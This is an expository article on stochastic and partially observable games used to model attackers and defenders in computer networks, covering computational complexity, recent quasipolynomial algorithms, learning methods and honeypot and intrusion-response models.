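Lye and Wing acknowledge that costs can be hard to quantify and transition probabilities may be unavailable. They also call the administrator's side of the example simplistic, because the administrator acts only after suspecting an attack. For larger networks, they planned to generate the states automatically from attack graphs and split the game into smaller parts. One of their university's network managers told them the results were useful, but Lye and Wing did not test the strategies against attacks.

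The journal version, published in 2005, reported more than one equilibrium. Zhang, Jiang and Ding (2015), in *Modelling and Analysis of Network Security* (an earlier paper with the same main title as Zhang, Jiang and Wu's), count three and reject one as invalid. They object that it includes pairs of actions for which the model lists no next state. In one such pair, the attacker does nothing and the administrator removes a sniffer detector while the file-transfer service is under attack.

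This objection is right that the published transition table has a gap, but the gap doesn't show that the strategies aren't an equilibrium. In a complete stochastic game, every pair of actions leads to a next state, and spreading the leftover probability evenly may have filled such gaps in the original program. The 2015 paper also solves a different game, in which the administrator learns of each attack before responding. Its method looks only for strategies without randomisation and takes 3.7 seconds to find the two remaining equilibria.

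In their later paper, Zhang and colleagues report that these two differ only when the web server has been hacked. The administrator immediately removes the compromised account in one, and installs a sniffer detector in the other to find out what the attacker wants. The 2002 solution mixes these responses, with most of the probability on removing the account.

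## How hard the computation is and how large games are approximated

Lye and Wing's program took about 45 minutes to solve a game with 18 states. Ten machines, each either compromised or safe, give 1,024 states, so it matters how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the game. Complexity theory measures the number of steps against the length of the input, which here is the number of digits needed to write down the payoffs, probabilities and discount factor. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of that length. Whether such an algorithm exists depends on whether the game is zero-sum and whether the players move at the same time.

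### Zero-sum games and discount factors near 1

For a fixed discount factor γ, Shapley's recursion approximates the values of a zero-sum game in polynomial time. Cutting the error by a factor of K takes at most about ln K / ln(1/γ) rounds, and each round requires solving one small linear program (LP) per state. At γ = 0.99, a millionfold reduction takes at most about 1,375 rounds, or 1.4 million LPs for a game with 1,024 states.

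The number of rounds is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − γ), so the guarantee fails if γ can be arbitrarily close to 1. For example, γ = 1 − 2⁻⁴⁰ can be written in forty binary digits, but halving the error then takes about 760 billion rounds, and one more digit doubles that number. Few security models have γ nearly so close to 1. Even with one-second stages and contests that last a month on average, halving the error takes about 1.8 million rounds.

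Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, present an algorithm whose running time depends on 1/(1 − γ) only through its logarithm. It works for any rule that shrinks the largest difference between two sets of guesses, as Shapley's step does. Scaling the payoffs so that all values lie between 0 and 1 places the true values inside a cube with one dimension per state. In each round, the algorithm cuts an eighth off every dimension, from the top or the bottom. A state's true value can't be close to both ends, so at least one of the two cuts is safe. After 104 rounds, the cube is less than a millionth wide, whatever the discount factor.

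It is hard to decide which cut is safe for every state at once. The algorithm splits the states into two groups and solves each group while holding the other group's values at the middle of the cube. The answers are reliable only for states whose values are extremely close to an edge, so the algorithm repeats the test on many shifted versions of the cube and combines the results by majority vote, a machine-learning technique called boosting.

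The total time is quasipolynomial, so it grows faster than any fixed power of the input length but much more slowly than an exponential. For an input of L = 1,024 bits, L² is about a million, a typical quasipolynomial such as 2 to the power (log₂ L)² is about 10³⁰, and 2 to the power L is about 10³⁰⁸. Shapley's recursion therefore remains the better choice for an analyst with an ordinary discount factor.

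Shapley's step has the further property that raising the guesses never lowers the results. Soleymani and Farina report that an earlier paper, Batziou and colleagues' *Monotone Contractions* (2025), used this to reduce the number of evaluations, but the exponent in its bound is still a third of the number of states.

Approximate values also give good strategies. If every value is correct to within ε, a player who solves the tables built from those values loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) compared with optimal play. To be within one minute of the best possible result at γ = 0.99, a defender needs values accurate to about 0.005 minutes.

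Exact values can be irrational, as in the two-state game when the exploit always works. An exact answer must then give a polynomial equation and specify which of its solutions is the value. The equation's degree can grow exponentially with the number of states. An approximation is enough for a defender, since nobody knows the payoffs to more than a few digits.

### General-sum games and PPAD

In general-sum games, even a single stage is hard to solve, because finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player payoff table is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution must exist because a path that starts somewhere must also end somewhere.

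The Lemke-Howson algorithm and the homotopy methods follow paths like those in the following problem. A huge but finite collection of points is joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. One point has an arrow out but none in. The path from that point must end somewhere, because it can never return to a point it has left. The task is to find that endpoint or the end of some other path. A short program gives the arrows at any point, but 100 binary digits can label 2¹⁰⁰ points, so following the path could take impractically long.

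"Complete" means that every problem in PPAD can be translated into an equilibrium problem, so a fast algorithm for equilibria would solve them all, but nobody has found one. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of OpenAI's papers, lists a "PCP theorem" for PPAD among the company's 2026 results. Such theorems usually help to show that even approximate solutions are hard to find.

Deng and colleagues proved that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium of a discounted general-sum stochastic game is also PPAD-complete. The hardness follows from the one-stage result, since a payoff table is a game with one state. Their contribution was to show that the problem stays in PPAD when states and transitions are added. Shapley's zero-sum games seem to be easier. Batziou and colleagues showed that approximating their values is in UEOPL, a smaller class in which there is only one path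 and one endpoint.

A weaker kind of equilibrium, the correlated equilibrium, can be easier to compute. A mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately tells each player which one to take, and neither player gains by disobeying. In the game where an attacker lingers or grabs and a defender patches or disconnects, the mediator could toss a fair coin to choose between lingering with patching and grabbing with disconnecting. The attacker's average payoff would be 1.5 and the defender's −2.5, both better than in the equilibrium where they randomise separately. For a single stage, a linear program finds a correlated equilibrium quickly, because the conditions are linear in the probabilities of the pairs.

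This does not extend to stationary strategies. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that finding even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard. In the coarse version, players must decide whether to obey the mediator's recommendation before they hear it. The result holds for two players who take turns, with a fixed discount factor and a fixed tolerance for error. Because only one player moves in each state of such a game, the mediator has no simultaneous choices to correlate, so allowing correlation does not make the problem easier.

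The problem becomes easy again if the strategies may depend on time. The analyst cuts the game off after enough stages that the rest hardly affect the payoffs, then uses backward induction, solving one LP per state at each stage. But this solution needs a mediator, which an attacker and a defender seldom have, and a different strategy for every stage is awkward to use. A defender may do better to compute the cautious strategy from the zero-sum game in which the attacker only wants to cause harm. This takes polynomial time for a fixed discount factor.

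### Turn-based games and the results of 2026

For decades, turn-based games were one of the best-known open cases. Chatterjee, Meggendorfer and colleagues describe the standard form in *Faster Algorithm for Turn-based Stochastic Games with Bounded Treewidth*. Each state belongs to one player or to chance, and one player tries to reach a target state while the other tries to prevent it. An optimal strategy names one action per state, and anyone given one can check what it guarantees by solving a Markov decision process (MDP). So a short proof exists both when the value exceeds a given threshold and when it doesn't. Most problems with short proofs for both answers have turned out to have polynomial-time algorithms.

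In 2023, however, Chatterjee and colleagues reported that every known deterministic algorithm for these games took exponential time in the worst case. They found a faster one for graphs that are close to trees. It guesses the value of one state, solves the simpler game in which that state's value is fixed at the guess, and checks whether a single step from the state would give a higher value. If so, the guess was too low. Each repetition halves the range in which the value can lie.

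The fastest randomised algorithms already ran in subexponential time. In July 2026, an improved analysis of one of them gave an expected time of e^(c√(n ln(m/n))), where c is a constant, n is the number of states and m ≥ 2n is the number of actions.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics, as Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reports. They include quasipolynomial algorithms for three types of game:

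- Deterministic mean-payoff games, where players take turns to move along a graph and care about their average payoff.
- Stochastic mean-payoff games, which add states where chance decides the move.
- Mean-payoff parity games, which add a condition on the states that play visits infinitely often. Researchers use such conditions to check software.

The algorithm Lu and colleagues describe for stochastic games takes whole-number payoffs and rational probabilities and finds every state from which the average payoff is at least zero. To test another threshold, the analyst subtracts that threshold from every payoff and runs the algorithm again.

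Soleymani and Farina independently found a quasipolynomial-time method for turn-based stochastic games in the same month. Their method relies only on the fact that the value step is a contraction. It gives exact values when players take turns, because the values are then fractions with denominators of limited size, and a close enough approximation identifies the right fraction. For Shapley's simultaneous-move games, it gives only approximate values.

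In mean-payoff games, finding optimal strategies from known values is as hard as solving the game, according to *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026). The average payoff may be the same from every state, and then the values don't indicate which moves are good. An analyst can still find an optimal strategy by deleting actions one at a time, solving the game again after each deletion, and keeping only the deletions that leave the values unchanged.

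#### From linear programming to games

Within weeks of OpenAI's LP algorithm of November 2026, Lu and colleagues adapted its method of searching for prices to turn-based games without chance. Their algorithm keeps one strategy for each player and calculates what each strategy guarantees. Every round improves the strategies and at least halves the largest gap between the two guarantees. The possible gaps fall into a limited number of size ranges, so the gap must reach zero after polynomially many rounds. Deterministic mean-payoff games can therefore be solved in polynomial time.

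The algorithm then adds the chance states back one by one. It treats the value of each chance state as an unknown x and runs the solver for the simpler game without that state. Whenever the solver has to compare two quantities that depend on x, the algorithm settles the comparison by solving the simpler game with x set to the value that makes them equal. Each chance state therefore roughly squares the running time. For a game of size N with k chance states, the running time is N raised to the power c·2ᵏ, where c is a constant.

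In a network model, each exploit that might fail can add a chance state. With ten chance states, the exponent is up to 1,024 times as large as with none. The quasipolynomial algorithms have no such restriction.

The November release also includes a negative result about the simplex method, which many LP solvers use. The textbook version moves from corner to corner along the edges of the feasible region. OpenAI proved that even the shortest such path can exceed any polynomial bound. Huiberts expects little practical effect, because working solvers don't follow the textbook version closely and the smallest counterexample has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions. The LPs in Shapley's recursion have as many variables as a player has actions.

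#### What turn-based algorithms can do for security games

Most security games have simultaneous moves, which these exact algorithms don't cover. An analyst can turn such a game into a turn-based one by always letting one player see the other's action before choosing. The defender's expected loss in the turn-based game is an upper bound on the expected loss in the original game if the attacker sees the defender's action, and a lower bound if the defender sees the attacker's.

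In the original two-state game, the bounds are:

| | Defender sees the attacker's action | Simultaneous moves | Attacker sees the defender's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 1 | 2.67 |
| Foothold | 0 | 5 | 8 |

The bounds are far apart because neither player can surprise the other in a turn-based game. They would be tighter in a network where a player's predictability matters less.

### Splitting a game into phases

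Large games often become manageable when play can't return to an earlier phase. The analyst solves the last phase, replaces it with the values of its starting states, and then solves the phase before it. The two-state game can't be split like this, because a successful scan takes the attacker back to the beginning.

Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, in *How Shall We Play a Game?*, apply this idea to a contest between two countries or teams that may each discover the same unknown software flaw. A player who knows the flaw can attack with it, keep it for later, or disclose it and release a patch. Attacking is risky because the victim may capture the exploit and use it against the attacker, which Bao and colleagues call a ricochet. Disclosure is risky too, because the opponent can study the patch and build an exploit before everyone has installed the patch.

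Neither player knows whether the other has found the flaw, so the full game has hidden information. Bao and colleagues replace this uncertainty by including in the state each player's estimated probability that the other knows the flaw. Both players can calculate these probabilities from skill levels, which are public in the model. Disclosure, which can't be undone, divides the game into two phases.

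After one player discloses the flaw, the opponent's best strategy is to attack as soon as it has an exploit, because an attack can't reveal a flaw the discloser already knows. Since the opponent's strategy is fixed, the discloser faces an MDP and only has to decide when to attack.

For example, suppose an attack is worth 10 times the share of the victim's machines without the patch, and the victim captures the exploit half the time. If 80% of the opponent's machines are unpatched, the discloser gains 8 by attacking. If 20% of its own machines will be unpatched in the next round and none after that, its expected loss from a ricochet is only 1, so it should attack. Suppose instead that 10% of the opponent's machines are unpatched, and that the discloser will have 90% and then 80% unpatched in the two rounds before the opponent could have built its own exploit. The discloser would then gain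 1 by attacking and lose 8.5 on average from a ricochet, so it should patch first.

Bao and colleagues' program finds strategies within seconds, including plans to patch for two rounds and then attack. In some games, both players do best to disclose, whereas in an earlier one-shot model at least one player should always attack. Bao and colleagues calculate that the team Shellphish, which came third in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge for automated hacking systems, would have done much better if it had used their strategy.

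However, the recursion for the first phase doesn't always find an equilibrium. It finds player 2's most damaging reply to each of player 1's actions, then picks the action with the best result for player 1. This solves a turn-based game in which player 2 sees player 1's choice. With the attacker as player 1, this rule would give both states of the two-state game a value of 0 instead of 1 and 5. The rule is correct only if every table has a stable pair of fixed choices.

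The estimated probabilities also don't account for some evidence. Suppose a player believes there is a 50% chance that the opponent has an exploit, expects an opponent with one to attack, and would detect an attack 80% of the time. If the player detects nothing, the probability should fall to 1/6, but the published update doesn't lower it. Two formulas also appear to contain mistakes. One swaps the probabilities of knowing and not knowing the flaw, and the other makes attacks more valuable as more machines receive the patch.

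Bao and colleagues state that their algorithm runs in polynomial time. This is plausible if each player's chance of capturing an exploit is constant, because a probability in the state then depends only on the number of past attacks, not their order. If the chance changes from round to round, every pattern of attacks can lead to a different state, and the number of patterns doubles each round.

### Looking for a cheaper kind of strategy

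Another way to save work is to search only among strategies of a convenient form. In *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a repeated game in which a defender covers one of K targets at each stage, and both players' choices may depend on the previous stage. Finding the defender's best commitment requires solving an optimisation program with K³ yes-or-no variables (1,000 for ten targets), and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

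A zero-determinant strategy instead fixes a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the attacker does. It relies on a simple fact about long games. Take the probability that the defender covers a target in the next stage, and subtract 1 if the defender covered it in the last stage. Over a long game, the average of this difference is zero, because each "next" stage soon becomes the "last" one. The defender chooses the probabilities so that, after every possible outcome, a weighted sum of these differences equals

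α × (defender's payoff) + β × (attacker's payoff) + c.

The long-run average of this expression must then be zero too. The defender only needs to choose good values for α, β and c, which takes much less computation. Cheng and colleagues prove that the best such strategy can at most match the best commitment, and they give the exact conditions under which one exists.

The conditions can fail even in small games. In the zero-sum game with a web server and a mail server, the two payoffs are opposites, so the expression reduces to a multiple of the attacker's payoff plus a constant. To meet the conditions, it must be at most zero after the defender watches one server and at least zero after the defender watches the other. The attacker can get 0 in both cases, so the constant must be zero. The attacker can also get 2 when the defender watches the web server and 4 when the defender watches the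 mail server, so the multiple must be zero. No useful zero-determinant strategy therefore exists, although the equilibrium mixture limits the attacker's expected payoff to 4/3.

### Learning the values by playing

All of these methods need the transition probabilities. Reinforcement learning does without them and estimates the values from simulated play. Minimax-Q, which Michael Littman introduced in 1994, is a version of Shapley's recursion that works this way. It stores an estimate Q(s, a¹, a²) for every state and pair of actions. After each stage, it updates the estimate for the pair just played:

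new Q(s, a¹, a²) = (1 − η) × old Q(s, a¹, a²) + η × [payoff + γ × value of the next state's table].

The learning rate η sets how far one observation moves the estimate. Suppose that in the two-state game the estimate for attacking an idle defender is 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the Foothold table has a value of 4. If the attack succeeds, the new estimate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (0 + 1/2 × 4) = 1.1. If it fails and the Clean table has a value of 0.6, the estimate falls to 0.93. Over many attempts, the updates weight success and failure by their probabilities. The estimates converge to the true values if the players keep trying every pair of actions in every state and the learning rate falls at a suitable pace.

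A game with ten machines and five actions per player requires 25,600 estimates, compared with about 26 million transition probabilities. A table of estimates is still impossible for a computer network with a trillion states, so researchers train a neural network to estimate the values or choose the actions. The neural network can apply experience from one state to similar ones, but the learning is no longer guaranteed to converge.

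#### Self-play and double oracle

In self-play, each side trains against the other's latest strategy. The strategies can cycle without settling, as they would in the two-server game, where no pair of fixed choices is stable.

The double-oracle method prevents this by keeping the old strategies. Each player has a pool of plans, and the procedure repeats four steps:

1. Calculate or simulate the payoff for every attacking plan against every defending plan in the pools.
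2. Solve the resulting table as a zero-sum matrix game, which gives a mixture over each pool.
3. Find each player's best response to the other's mixture, by solving an MDP or training a learner.
4. Add these responses to the pools, and stop when neither player has found an improvement.

The table below shows the method applied to the two-state game, starting in the Clean state. A plan specifies one action for each state. All the defender's plans that block in Clean are equivalent because the attacker never gets in.

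| Round | Value with the current pools | Plan added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (attacker waits, defender always idle) | Attacker: attack, then exfiltrate |
| 2 | 6.67 | Defender: block |
| 3 | 2.11 | Defender: never block, but scan |
| 4 | 0 | Attacker: attack, then hide |
| 5 | 0.96 | None |

The method stops with three plans per player. A large network has an enormous number of possible plans, so the hope is that a small pool contains all the plans that matter.

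But the final value of 0.96 is below the true value of 1, which the attacker can guarantee against any defence. This happens because each player draws a plan once and keeps to it for the whole game. The defender's final mixture is to block with probability 0.24, scan without blocking with probability 0.54, and always idle with probability 0.22. An attacker who remembers earlier stages can work out which plan the defender drew. After one stage, the attacker knows whether the defender blocks, and after one stage in Foothold, whether the defender scans. By attacking first, hiding in the first stage after getting in, and then adapting, the attacker gains 2.41 from a clean start, over twice the game's value.

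Converting the mixture into a stationary strategy reduces the defender's worst-case loss. A defender who blocks with probability 0.24 at every stage in Clean and scans with probability 0.71 at every stage in Foothold loses at most 1.22. The stopping test also has to search for best responses beyond fixed plans, because otherwise the method can stop before it reaches an equilibrium of the stochastic game.

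### Testing defenders in simulated networks

CybORG is an open-source simulator in which programs learn to attack or defend a computer network. It is used in a series of public competitions called the CAGE challenges. The second challenge, held in 2022, had a network of 13 machines divided into users' computers, company servers and an operational section with one critical server. The defender could inspect machines, remove malicious programs, restore a machine from a clean copy or set up decoys.

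The scoring worked much like the payoffs in a stochastic game. The defender lost 0.1 points per stage for each user's computer under the attacker's full control, 1 for each such server, and 10 whenever the attacker disrupted the critical server. It also lost 1 each time it restored a machine. Contests lasted 30, 50 or 100 stages, and the defender had only partial information about the state.

The organisers ranked entries by their total scores against scripted attackers. One attacker knew the layout and headed straight for the critical server, another explored the network one part at a time, and a third did nothing. A high score therefore shows that a defence works against these attackers, but it does not measure exploitability.

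The two-state game shows how different the two measures can be. Suppose a competition uses two scripted attackers that attack a clean machine at every opportunity. After getting in, one would exfiltrate data and the other would hide. A defender trained against them learns to block at every stage and gains 2 on average against each, the best possible score. But this defender loses 4 against an attacker who simply waits, while the equilibrium defence loses 1.

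In a small game, an analyst can measure this weakness exactly by fixing the defence and solving the attacker's MDP. In a simulator like CybORG, analysts usually train a new attacker against the finished defence instead. The damage this attacker causes is a lower limit on the damage the best attacker could cause, since training may have missed a better strategy. If the new attacker fails, the defence may be strong, or the training may have been too short.

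## When the defender cannot see the state

The equilibrium defence in the two-state game blocks a quarter of the time when the machine is clean and scans five-eighths of the time when the attacker has a foothold. To follow it, the defender has to know which state the machine is in, which is usually the hardest thing to find out on a real network. Defenders see alerts and log entries, but ordinary users cause many of these, and an intruder tries to cause as few as possible. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats*, cite a report that US companies in 2018 took an average of 197 days to detect a data breach and another 69 to contain it.

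Lye and Wing gave the administrator nothing to do in states where the compromise is invisible. A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) instead lets the defender act on incomplete evidence. It has the same states, actions, payoffs and discount factor as an ordinary stochastic game, plus a set of observations for each player. The transition function becomes P(s′, o | s, a¹, a²), the probability that the network moves to state s′ and the players receive the observations o. The players don't see the state itself, and they usually can't see their payoffs during play either, since the defender could infer from a sudden loss of 10 that someone is exfiltrating data.

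### Updating a belief

A defender who can't see the state can still work out how likely each state is. This probability distribution over states is the defender's belief, written b(s). After taking action a² and observing o, the defender updates it by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = Σ b(s) σ¹(a¹ | s) P(s′, o | s, a¹, a²) / Pr(o),

where the sum runs over the present states s and attacking actions a¹, and σ¹ is the attacker's strategy. Dividing by Pr(o), the total probability of the observation, makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

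Suppose that in the two-state game an alarm sounds at the end of a stage with probability 0.8 if the attacker has a foothold (the hit rate) and 0.1 if the machine is clean (the false-alarm rate). The defender starts with a belief of 0.1 in a foothold and stays idle. The attacker attacks a clean machine half the time, and the exploit works half the time, so a clean machine falls with probability 1/4. Before hearing the alarm, the defender's belief should therefore rise to 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.325. An alert then raises it to

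0.325 × 0.8 / (0.325 × 0.8 + 0.675 × 0.1) = 0.79.

Silence lowers it to 0.065/(0.065 + 0.6075), or about 0.10, roughly where it began.

The calculation uses the attacker's strategy, which the defender doesn't observe. If the attacker attacked only one time in fifty, the same alert would raise the belief to just 0.49. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has a single decision-maker, the probability of each change of state is known, so the belief follows from the evidence alone. In a game, the meaning of an alert depends on how the attacker behaves, which in turn depends on how the defender will react to alerts, so an equilibrium has to determine the defender's beliefs and both players' strategies together.

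### Beliefs about beliefs

If the attacker is also uncertain, the defender needs more than a belief about the network. Suppose an attacker doesn't know whether an exploit set off an alarm. Whether to pause the attack depends on what the attacker thinks the defender believes, so the defender has to estimate that too. The attacker then has to estimate the defender's estimate, and so on indefinitely.

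A defender who cannot see the state can plan for every possible history of observations, but the number of plans grows very quickly with the number of stages. If the defender has two actions and either receives an alert or doesn't after each stage, a five-stage game has 31 possible histories to plan for, and so 2³¹ plans, or about two billion. With ten stages there are about 10³⁰⁸. Even the single-player problem is hard, and for some versions of it no algorithm can always find the answer.

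Researchers have therefore looked for games in which the regress stops. In *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Public Observations*, Horák and Bosanský study games where each player can reconstruct the other's beliefs. They closely approximate the values of games with hundreds of states. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2022) and *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025) address zero-sum games in which both players face uncertainty. But most security work uses a simpler case.

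### An attacker who sees everything

In a one-sided POSG, the attacker knows everything except the defender's next move, including the state, the defender's past actions and every alert the defender has received. The attacker can therefore calculate the defender's belief about the state exactly. The defender does not need to guess the attacker's belief, because the attacker always knows the state.

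Assuming a fully informed attacker overstates what real attackers know, but in a zero-sum game the assumption is a cautious one. Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2020) point out in *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that a defence that guarantees a result against a fully informed attacker keeps that guarantee against one who knows less.

The assumption also makes the value of the game a convex function of the defender's belief. The attacker sees the true state and responds to it as well as possible, so any fixed plan for the defender has a definite worst-case payoff in each state. The plan's payoff at a belief b is the average of these payoffs, weighted by b. Plotted against b, this is a straight line, or a flat surface when there are more than two states. The defender picks the best plan for the current belief, so the value of the game is the maximum of many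 straight lines, which is convex. If the value is measured as a loss, the function is concave instead.

The last stage of the two-state game shows this. Suppose the defender can scan or stay idle without knowing the state, and that scanning a clean machine also costs 4 in downtime. Two plans matter:

- Stay idle. The loss is 0 if the machine is clean and 10 if the attacker has a foothold, so it is 10b when the belief in a foothold is b.
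- Scan with probability 5/7. The expected loss is 20/7, or about 2.86, in either state.

The lines cross at b = 2/7. The defender should ignore the risk when its belief b is below this value and scan with probability 5/7 when b is above it.

The shape of the curve also determines how much an alarm reduces the expected loss. At a belief of 0.325, before any alarm sounds, the expected loss is 2.86. With the alarm, the defender hears an alert about a third of the time and still expects to lose 2.86. The rest of the time the defender stays idle and expects to lose 0.97, which brings the average to 1.59. An alarm that misses a fifth of intrusions therefore still removes nearly half of the expected loss in this stage.

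Zheng, Jung and Lin (2021), in *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, question the assumption that the defender never sees the attacker's actions. If the defender can detect them, each action reveals some of what the attacker knows, so an action that helps the attacker now may hurt the attacker later.

### Heuristic search value iteration

When the defender can see the state, Shapley's recursion stores one number per state. A program can't store a number for every belief, because there are infinitely many. Horák and colleagues' algorithm, heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), adapts a POMDP method that keeps two approximations of the defender's value and narrows the gap between them.

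The lower approximation is the highest of a finite set of straight lines, each a payoff the defender can guarantee. The first line comes from a defender who chooses at random, which leaves the attacker with an ordinary MDP. The upper approximation joins up a finite set of points, each a belief with a value that the defender can't exceed. Its first points come from the game in which the defender sees the state. The program then repeats these steps:

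1. Start at the initial belief and solve the present stage twice, once with each approximation standing in for the future.
2. Use the solutions to add a new line to the lower approximation and a new point to the upper one.
3. Look at every belief the defender might hold next, and move to the one with the largest excess gap between the approximations, weighted by the probability of reaching it.
4. Continue until no reachable belief has an excess gap, then go back through the visited beliefs and update each one again.

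"Excess" means above the tolerance at that depth. Errors in later stages count for less, so the tolerance grows by a factor of about 1/γ per stage. With γ = 0.95 and a target error of 1 at the start, a gap of about 2.8 is acceptable twenty stages later.

Solving a stage takes one linear program. Its unknowns are the joint probabilities that the network is in state s and the attacker takes action a¹. The defender's belief after observing o, multiplied by the probability Pr(o) of that observation, is linear in these unknowns, so the program does not need to divide by Pr(o).

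Horák and colleagues prove that the algorithm always stops. After a search ends at some belief, the approximations are close enough at that belief and at all beliefs within a small fixed distance of it. No later search can end in this neighbourhood at the same depth, and only finitely many such neighbourhoods fit into the set of beliefs.

#### Why the belief is not enough to play

Once a POMDP's values are known, the best action at any belief follows directly. In a one-sided game, an attacker may be able to exploit a defender who chooses actions this way. Suppose the attacker secretly infects one of two servers, and the defender can then inspect one of them. In equilibrium the attacker chooses each server half the time, so the defender's belief is 50–50 and both inspections look equally good. But if the defender always inspects the first server, the attacker will always infect the second.

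To solve this, the defender keeps track of both the belief and one of the lines from the lower approximation, which gives the payoff to guarantee in each state, including unlikely ones. At each stage, the defender picks a mixture of actions and new guarantees for each possible observation, so that together they meet the old guarantees.

#### Sizes and times

Horák and colleagues tested the algorithm on several kinds of game, with payoffs on a scale of about 100 and a target gap of 1. In the pursuit games, two pursuers on a grid hunt an evader they can't see. In the search games, an intruder tries to pass two guarded zones and can pause to clean up any traces.

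| Game | States | Transitions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, 3 × 3 grid | 143 | 2,671 | 4.5 seconds |
| Pursuit, 3 × 8 grid | 3,171 | 92,531 | Unsolved after 10 hours |
| Search, two guards | 964 | 9,633 | 640 seconds |
| Search, three guards | 4,656 | 121,239 | 560 seconds |

The number of states is a poor guide to how hard a game is to solve. The search game with three guards is nearly five times as large as the one with two, but it is quicker to solve because coordination is harder with a single guard in the first zone. The discount factor also matters. *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* finds that the original algorithm is infeasible when the discount factor is very close to 1, as it would be in a model with short stages. It proposes another version for games that continue until one side reaches a goal.

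#### Honeypots against an intruder on the move

*Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to an attacker moving through a network towards a target machine. At each stage, the attacker picks a route to the target from any infected machine, and the defender secretly places a honeypot, a decoy that detects intruders, on one link. If the route avoids the honeypot, the attacker reaches the target and the game ends. Otherwise the attacker incurs a penalty, the defender learns of the encounter, and both sides choose again. The defender tries to maximise the attacker's losses.

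The state is the set of infected machines, so a network of n machines has 2ⁿ⁻² + 1 states. An 11-machine network has only 513 states, but the original algorithm used up the computer's 32 GB of memory on half of the networks of that size.

The compact version replaces the full belief with one number per machine, the probability that it is infected. This loses information. If two machines each have a 50% chance of infection, the attacker might hold both half the time or always exactly one. The algorithm lets the attacker choose the most favourable full belief consistent with these probabilities, so its answer never overstates the attacker's expected cost. It handled networks of 17 machines, with up to 32,769 states, in under 1 GB. On networks of 5 to 10 machines, where it could be compared with the original algorithm, the loss in quality was at most 1%.

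This is a good result for a small model, but the model assumes that the honeypot always detects an attacker on its link, which favours the defender. It also assumes that an attacker who avoids the honeypot always gets through and that the defender has no other source of alerts, both of which favour the attacker.

### Hidden types instead of hidden states

In Huang and Zhu's model, the players are instead uncertain about each other. The defender can see what a user does but not whether the user is legitimate or hostile. The user doesn't know whether the defender is "sophisticated", with good detection tools, or "primitive". These private facts, called the players' types, stay fixed throughout the game, which has a known number of stages. The game is general-sum because a defence that stops an attacker may also hinder a legitimate user.

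Each player uses the other's actions to update a belief about the other's type. Suppose one user in ten is hostile, and that hostile users ask for administrator rights with probability 0.6 and legitimate ones with probability 0.1. A request then raises the probability that the user is hostile from 0.1 to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.09) = 0.4. An attacker who knows this may ask only as often as a legitimate user would. The defender then learns nothing from a request, but the attacker usually does not get the rights.

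The solution concept is a perfect Bayesian Nash equilibrium. It requires each type of each player to act optimally from every stage onward, given its beliefs, and the beliefs to follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Beliefs depend on earlier stages and optimal strategies depend on later ones, so Huang and Zhu's algorithm alternates between the two. It fixes a sequence of beliefs, solves a nested series of optimisation problems for the corresponding strategies, recalculates the beliefs from those strategies, and repeats.

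Their case study is the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark model of a chemical plant. The attacker gets in through a phishing email, gains higher privileges and then falsifies sensor readings so that the plant runs less efficiently without setting off an alarm. They find that defending only at the last stage is usually too late. They also find that a defender who learns from the user's behaviour makes the attacker more cautious, and that hiding how good the defences are reduces successful attacks.

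The model is better suited to assessing a suspicious account than a network with an unknown number of infected machines. With two types on each side, each player's belief about the other's type is a single number, however many stages the game has. The defender needs a starting probability that a user is hostile and separate payoffs for each type. The players' actions fully determine the next state, so the model does not naturally represent an exploit that fails by chance.

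### Intrusion response as a stopping problem

Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, keep the state hidden from the defender but use only three states: no intrusion is under way, an intrusion is under way, or the game has ended. The defender's belief is therefore a single number, the probability of an intrusion. The attacker sees everything, as in Horák's model, and decides only when to start or abandon the intrusion.

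The defender has seven responses and must use them in order. The first revokes user certificates and recovers compromised accounts, the second blocks suspicious addresses, the next four drop more and more of the traffic that triggers alerts, and the last cuts off all access from outside. At each stage the defender decides only whether to take the next step or wait, which makes this an optimal stopping problem. The penalty for responding when no intrusion is under way is a fixed amount divided by the number of responses left, so it is seven times as large for the last response as for the first. The reward for responding to a real intrusion grows in the same way, and the defender also receives a penalty for every stage of an undisturbed intrusion.

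#### Thresholds

Hammar and Stadler prove that, against any fixed attacker, the defender has a best response that takes the next defensive step exactly when the belief in an intrusion reaches a threshold. The thresholds rise as the defender uses up its responses, so revoking certificates takes less evidence than closing the gateway. The attacker's best response also has thresholds, provided the defender becomes more likely to act as the belief rises and always acts when certain of an intrusion. The attacker then starts an intrusion only if the defender is unlikely to respond, and abandons one if a response is likely.

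The result for the defender requires that a higher alert count always be stronger evidence of an intrusion. Hammar and Stadler checked this condition on their data and found that it held almost everywhere.

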